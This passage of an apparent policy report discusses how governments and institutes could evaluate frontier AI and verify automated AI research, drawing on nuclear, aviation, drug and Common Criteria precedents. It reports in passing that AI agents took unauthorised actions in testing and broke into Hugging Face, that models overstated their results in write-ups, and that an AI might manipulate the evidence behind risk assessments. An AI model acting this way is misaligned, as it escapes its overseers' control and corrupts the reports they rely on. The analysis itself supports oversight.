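*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), a press account published the next day, listed only six countries, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and added a tenth company, Sakana AI. The Dutch government's list is probably more reliable. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Germany and the European Commission, which had backed the Call for Control, are also missing from the Dutch list.

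Paris went furthest of the three on shared evaluation. The signatories agreed to "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public repository, which could include testing protocols and results. They also committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and recognised that the Network could help make results comparable.

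The developers' promise on access has more qualifications. They will support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Those arrangements could include one in which American agencies test first. If OpenAI and Anthropic had made this promise in September, when the White House was asking them to hold models back from Britain, they could probably have complied with that request without breaking the promise.

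### Does the Paris text have any force?

According to Stanciuc, CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc also noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The text supports both criticisms, since it contains no capability threshold, no deadline for the repository and no penalty for a company that ignores the declaration. The signatories did not name a body to decide which findings are too sensitive to publish, so each can apparently decide for itself.

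Macron defended the outcome the same day, writing that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. The declaration argues that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

A binding treaty would have taken far longer to negotiate, and some of these companies might have refused to sign a text with penalties. CeSIA is right about the declaration's legal force, but outsiders can fairly easily check whether the signatories keep their promise to publish in a standard format, because they can see whether the repository exists and whether OpenAI's results are in it. It will be harder to hold the signatories to the promises qualified by "where appropriate".

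### Who pays and approves the evaluators?

The British institute is funded by the government, so a developer can't cut its budget. But a developer can withhold its next model, which may be almost as effective. In August 2026 the institute's testers found OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory, a finding that a company might prefer to avoid. Anthropic has not explained its decision about Mythos 5.1. There is no evidence that the finding influenced it, and American policy is a likelier reason. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute which relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

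Private evaluators depend on developers even more. METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. METR explained that it had received sensitive information for the evaluation, and said its other published reports had not needed such approval. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, but readers had to trust that it had not used the review to soften the conclusions.

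The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for independent outside evaluators to assess the riskiest models. The developer chooses the evaluators, and there are exceptions, such as when it has searched for suitable ones and found none. In the United States, the government now also has a say in which partners receive a covered model early, so an evaluator could need approval from both the company and the White House.

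In October 2026, a dispute arose over contact between outside evaluators and a company's own staff. OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

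The three researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. A company must be able to punish careless handling of secrets, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule for sincere safety reasons. But evaluators need candid answers from employees about how a model was trained and where it might fail. If employees think a frank conversation could get them fired, evaluators will learn less, even if OpenAI did not intend that.

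A month later OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration, in which developers recognise the importance of reporting lines that protect internal researchers. The governments that signed went a little further and committed to offering whistleblowers secure and confidential channels.

### Who has to act on a result?

No government has bound itself to act on another country's test of an AI model, and neither the laws nor the three commitments described here require developers to act on one. In Paris, the developers promised to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Under that wording, a government could recognise a foreign standard, but it would not have to accept a foreign laboratory's finding that a model does not meet that standard.

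The European Commission comes closest to having power over a foreign developer. It could investigate an American model because of a worrying British test result, and could eventually restrict that model throughout the EU. But it has no obligation to open a case based on another country's findings, and it would have to reach its own conclusion under EU law.

A developer could also commit itself to acting on a tester's findings. California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. If a company's framework said it would delay a release whenever the British institute found a certain ability in the model, California could fine the company for releasing the model anyway. The fine would be at most $1 million per violation, and the company could avoid it by never making the promise.

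Suppose the British institute receives a new American model and finds that the model completes the 32-step network attack in all ten attempts. The institute can tell the developer, warn other governments through the Five Eyes and, if the terms of its access allow, publish the result. It cannot delay the release. The developer may wait, as companies have done when their own tests worried them, or it may argue that its safeguards are good enough and release the model anyway.

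## Which precedent could settle whether AI research has been automated?

Finding out whether an American developer's AI now does most of the company's own research would be harder for the British institute than testing the AI on a network attack, which outsiders can watch. The evidence about research is mostly in the company's internal records, and the AI that does the work may be a model the company never sells.

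None of the four precedents could settle on its own whether AI research has been automated. Inspectors would get closest to the evidence, but they would first need an agreed way to measure automation. Automated research could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner, and a finding that it exists would give the institution proposed in the Call for Control a reason to convene governments.

### The developers' thresholds

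Three leading developers publish capability thresholds for automated AI research. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July and the April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) each include one test of how fast AI is progressing and another of whether AI could replace the researchers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has a High level and a more serious Critical level. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

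| Developer | Speed of progress | Replacement of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Overall capabilities improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research | Models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost |
| Google | AI has helped to make progress accelerate substantially "from historical rates" | A model could fully automate the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
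| OpenAI (Critical) | A new generation of model takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | A superhuman AI research scientist |

OpenAI's High level is much lower. A model reaches it if it helps as much, compared with a 2024 baseline, as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' progress in one. If a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, its effective computing power grows ninefold a year. At double the rate, it would grow 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic (2026) tightened this wording in April, after readers pointed out that the previous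 version could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a weaker condition.

The same company can meet one threshold but not another. If AI let a developer make two and a half years' progress in one year, the developer would meet Anthropic's test but not OpenAI's, which requires five. Google gives no number, so its staff would have to decide whether the acceleration was substantial. An AI that could replace the researchers at three times their cost would meet Anthropic's replacement test but fail Google's. Google's phrase "any team" could mean every team or just one.

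When a model crosses a threshold, Google recommends stronger security against theft and requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model or puts it to high-risk internal use. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development.

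The companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold, and they can also change the thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic had a separate threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, but its current policy does not include it. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

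Outsiders test models' ability to automate AI research less than they test other abilities. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of OpenAI's framework, points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the company's report on GPT-5.5. American and British institutes had helped to test the model's hacking ability. The critique calls for independent bodies to decide whether a model has crossed the red line. Similarly, Google's October 2026 report on its Gemini 4 Argon model includes a section on independent testing for each of three kinds of misuse, but none in its assessment of AI research.

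A published threshold may settle little if people disagree about what it means, as they did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that OpenAI owed the public an explanation if the break-in did not count as Critical. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported another view, that the threshold might require a more severe type of vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

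### Why the evidence conflicts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reports that the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and that Argon scored above this trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

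In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also linked it to the company's faster launch schedule.

These statements sound contradictory but could both be true. If each new improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need ever more help from AI just to keep progress steady. Google's acceleration test would not detect this, because progress would still match historical rates. A less charitable explanation is that announcing an acceleration in a safety report would create obligations for Google, while mentioning self-improvement in an interview makes the company look advanced.

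AI can also write most of the code without speeding up research very much. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time between an idea and a result, and AI makes it ten times faster. Coding then takes 4% of the original time and the other work still takes 60%, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast. To double the speed, AI has to halve the total time, which includes the time researchers spend thinking and waiting for experiments.

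Two studies from October 2026 tested those other parts of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which had already been exposed to the human method, did better but did not fully solve the problem.

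Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* tested how well models choose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it would have grown eightfold in nine months, which implies that the best models at the start of that period needed more than three times as much computing power as the best human attempts.

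The results conflict partly because the studies tested different models, and Opus 5.5 is newer than the two models that failed Epoch AI's test. The studies also measured different abilities. A researcher can be very good at choosing the next experiment within a set task and still never invent an important method. Epoch AI's test is closer to measuring discoveries that advance the whole field, but it covers only one discovery, which most human researchers would probably also have missed. TasteVal covers more tasks and sets a demanding human baseline, although its experts were not necessarily as good as the developer's own staff.

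Neither study measured a company's overall rate of progress. Google's report did, but Google was judging itself. In an earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. This is another reason to keep the parts separate.

More data of the same kinds may not bring agreement. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes the range of opinion at a workshop on the subject. Some observers see companies' growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others consider it a mundane extension of existing software tools.

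### Inspectors inside the company

Under the nuclear model, an international inspectorate would visit each leading developer and report regularly on whether it had found any sign that AI research had crossed an agreed threshold. Inspectors would read experiment logs to see whether people or AI proposed each experiment, approved it and interpreted the result. They would also interview researchers, compare the company's capability index with results from their own tests, and check how much computing power the company had used.

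Some of the necessary records already exist or soon will. Google's framework lets the company use information about its own progress to judge whether it has reached a threshold. Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development, a goal it calls "eyes on everything".

The computing records would help inspectors find the cause of an acceleration. In Anthropic's example, effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, threefold from added computing power and threefold from better methods. A company that increased its computing power 27-fold, with the usual improvement in methods, would reach 81-fold growth without automating anything. From outside, this would look the same as progress from automated research. Google's explanation for Argon's high score is of this kind, and inspectors could check it against the records.

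Inspectors might not reach a conclusion quickly, however. Suppose a company's capability index normally rises by 10 points a year, and each reading has a standard error of 1.5 points. The difference between two readings then has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If the rate of progress doubles, the extra progress must reach about 3.3 standard errors, or 7 points, before inspectors can detect it as reliably as in the nuclear accounting example. At 10 extra points a year, that takes more than eight months, during which the company makes nearly seventeen months' worth of normal progress.

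OpenAI's leaders proposed something like an IAEA for superintelligence in May 2023. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London think tank, objected in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that AI and nuclear technology are too different. AI is certainly much harder to define and track than uranium. Anyone with a copy of a model can make another, and AI has no equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

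Some researchers have answered that inspectors could track the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI development, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. The researchers acknowledged that many of these technologies had not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

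This is a good answer if governments want to enforce a limit on computing power. It is less useful for automated research, because a chip uses the same electricity whether a person or an AI chose the experiment. Inspectors would have to rely on logs and interviews, which take much more judgement than counting.

Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, drew lessons from nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and from export controls. They emphasised robust verification, a balance between transparency and security, and the ability to adapt as technology changes. The Chemical Weapons Convention is perhaps more encouraging than the nuclear agreements, because its inspectors regularly visit private chemical plants and its rules let a company protect some commercial secrets during a challenge inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention is a warning, because it has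 no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it.

Unlike the IAEA, an AI inspectorate might also have to rely on logs that the system under inspection had helped to write. Anthropic warns that, by the time a model crosses the threshold, AI may be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. Inspectors would need records that the AI could not alter, and some way to confirm them with people who had done the work.

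The closest existing arrangement is Anthropic's external review. Outside experts with no financial interest in the company receive its risk report, with only legally required redactions, and have about 30 days to comment publicly. They do not receive the logs. Anthropic must commission the review only if it has concluded that a model crossed the threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request a review in other cases. A company that wrongly decided it was below the threshold would therefore not automatically receive the outside check most likely to correct the mistake.

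### A shared protocol and separate decisions

AI institutes could do as drug regulators do: agree on how developers should produce the evidence, then each decide whether a threshold had been crossed. Anthropic supports part of this idea, recommending in its policy that if countries regulate the risk themselves, they harmonise their rules, including their "standards of evidence", to avoid a race to the bottom.

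A protocol might require three kinds of evidence:

- a record of overall progress, adjusted for growth in computing power and staff
- a trial in which researchers do some tasks with AI and others, chosen at random, without it
- a set of research problems that the AI must solve with no human help

The trial matters because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR found in 2025 that experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Today's models are far more capable than the ones those developers used, so the 19% is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason not to rely on staff surveys. A trial would be harder to run now because a company might refuse to slow its best researchers by taking away their AI, and researchers who have worked with AI for years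 may no longer be a fair example of unaided work.

Testers need research problems based on discoveries that the model has not seen. The two newer models that Epoch AI tested already knew about the method they were supposed to invent, which made their better scores hard to interpret. Developers have suitable problems in their unpublished results. An institute could ask them for several discoveries made after a model's training ended, give the model only what the researchers knew beforehand, and measure how much of each gain it achieved. Each problem would be usable only until someone published the answer or trained a model on it.

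Suppose the protocol shows that AI achieves 60% of the human gain on average, halves the time the trial tasks take, and coincides with a 1.5-fold rise in the company's rate of progress. The British institute might conclude that this justifies tighter security, while the American one might decide that no threshold has been crossed because the rate has not doubled. Both would be using the same evidence, and other governments could see exactly where they disagreed. That would be considerably better than the present situation, in which Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each use a different test.

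The weak point is that the company would supply the data. It would run the trial itself, as drug companies do, and choose which discoveries to hand over, so a dishonest company could pick ones its model had failed to make. Drug regulators can send inspectors to a hospital to check for invented patients. AI institutes would need a similar right to check for discoveries the company had withheld, and in Britain and the United States they do not have one.

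### Certification at home and validation abroad

Under the aviation model, a developer's own government would certify that the company was below the threshold, or above it with adequate safeguards. For Google, that would be an American agency. Other governments would then validate the certificate by examining a few selected topics, such as how Google had worked out its historical rate of progress, without repeating the whole assessment.

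Inspection by a developer's own government could be faster than international inspection and more acceptable to developers, since they would show their most sensitive records only to that government. But no American agency has the power to do it. President Trump's June order rules out mandatory licences, and the tests it created concern hacking. California's SB 53 comes somewhat closer. It requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, though the developers still make those assessments themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to explain how the company meets Californian and EU requirements, has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but none named for automated research.

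A foreign authority would also have little power to insist on answers. EASA can refuse to approve an aircraft that an airline wants to import, which gives the manufacturer a strong reason to cooperate. A model that does research inside an American company is never exported, so a foreign authority has no similar approval to refuse. Even the European Commission's powers depend on the company placing a model on the European market.

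As a partial solution, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed an international organisation, drawing on bodies such as ICAO, that would certify jurisdictions rather than individual companies or models. A country would earn certification by having adequate rules for civilian AI and enforcing them. Other countries could then restrict exports of specialised chips to uncertified jurisdictions and ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from those jurisdictions.

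The import ban would give foreign governments power over AI that a company used only internally, because the company's products would still depend on it. Certifying a country is also less intrusive than inspecting a company, and it is already done in aviation. ICAO audits how well governments oversee aviation, and the FAA can stop airlines from adding flights to the United States if their home regulator falls short.

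However, the proposal would establish only that a developer's home regulator was competent to judge whether the developer had automated its AI research. Other countries would still have to believe the regulator's answer. Customs officials would also struggle to tell which goods were made using AI from an uncertified country, now that so many companies use AI. And a ban on American products would be extremely expensive for the governments that imposed it, which makes the threat less convincing.

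The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this model can fail. An American AI agency would probably depend even more on the developer's staff than the FAA did on Boeing's, because few people outside the leading companies know how to build frontier models. The government would also be judging companies whose lead it considers a national asset. Its request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold models from Britain suggests that security agencies might limit what a foreign validator could see.

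### A panel that reviews published evidence

A scientific panel modelled on the IPCC would collect what developers and researchers had published, state how far it agreed, and attach a level of confidence to each finding. On the evidence from October and November 2026, it might have high confidence that AI does much of the coding at leading developers. It could have only low confidence about whether any developer had crossed its own threshold, because the evidence was limited and the studies disagreed.

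That answer would be honest, and useful to governments with no testers of their own. A panel could also show that the three developers' thresholds are not equivalent, which might push the developers towards a common definition. But it couldn't inspect Google's logs to find out how the company calculated its capability index. It would also be slow for this subject. If efficiency at choosing experiments keeps doubling every three months, a report based on six-month-old evidence would describe models a quarter as efficient as the current ones.

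Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued for two separate assessments in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The UN would lead a broad one with wide political participation, and independent scientists would write a narrower one on the risks of advanced AI. The division makes sense because a body that represents nearly every country can't easily also be quick and specialised. Governments now have roughly this arrangement in the UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report, though Bengio has a leading role in both.

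Comparing two assessments could expose a mistake in either one, but on automated research both would depend on what the same few companies chose to publish. If Google's figures were wrong, both would probably repeat them. Before a panel could say anything firm, developers would have to publish more, such as how they define their baseline rate of progress and how much computing power went into each generation of models.

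### Common Criteria and the limits of recognition

About thirty countries already recognise one another's security tests on software and hardware under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. It grew out of a 1998 agreement among Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The maker of a product such as a firewall first writes down what the product is supposed to protect and against what threats, then pays a licensed laboratory to check these claims. A national certification body supervises the laboratory and issues a certificate, which the other members recognise without a second evaluation. Some members only accept certificates and do not issue them. Experts from other countries periodically assess each certification body.

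The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels, which describe how deeply the laboratory looked and not how secure the product is.

| Level | What the evaluation involves | Recognised under the arrangement? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functional testing | Yes |
| 2 | Testing informed by the product's structure | Yes |
| 3 | More methodical testing and checks on development | Only under a shared profile |
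| 4 | Methodical review of the design, including source code | Only under a shared profile |
| 5 and 6 | Partly formal methods of specifying and checking the design | No |
| 7 | Formal verification of the design | No |

A shared profile is a detailed set of requirements and tests that members develop together for one type of product. Until 2014, members recognised certificates up to level 4 with or without a shared profile. They then lowered the general limit to level 2, partly because they wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce. At higher levels, results depend more on the evaluators' skill and how hard they try to break the product. AI institutes have the same problem with elicitation.

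Without a profile, recognition therefore stops below the level at which evaluators must read any source code. Governments will accept a foreign laboratory's structured tests, but are more reluctant to rely on its judgement of a product's inner workings, especially when their own security depends on it. A smaller group of European countries did recognise higher levels for smart cards and a few similar devices. Their laboratories and certifiers specialised in these products and met regularly to agree on how to rate attacks.

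An evaluation of automated AI research would have to go much deeper than level 2. Evaluators would need the company's experiment logs and candid accounts from its researchers, and would have to judge how fast the company would have progressed without AI. No shared profile exists for such an evaluation. Governments could more realistically begin by recognising one another's results on a fixed set of unpublished research problems, while each decided for itself whether the company had crossed the threshold.

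A Common Criteria certificate also covers only one version of a product. If the maker changes the product, the certification body must decide whether the change is minor enough for the certificate to remain valid or a laboratory has to re-evaluate the product. Firewalls change slowly enough for this to work. But Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 before ENISA had started testing the older model, and a company whose AI was automating its research would presumably replace its models even faster.
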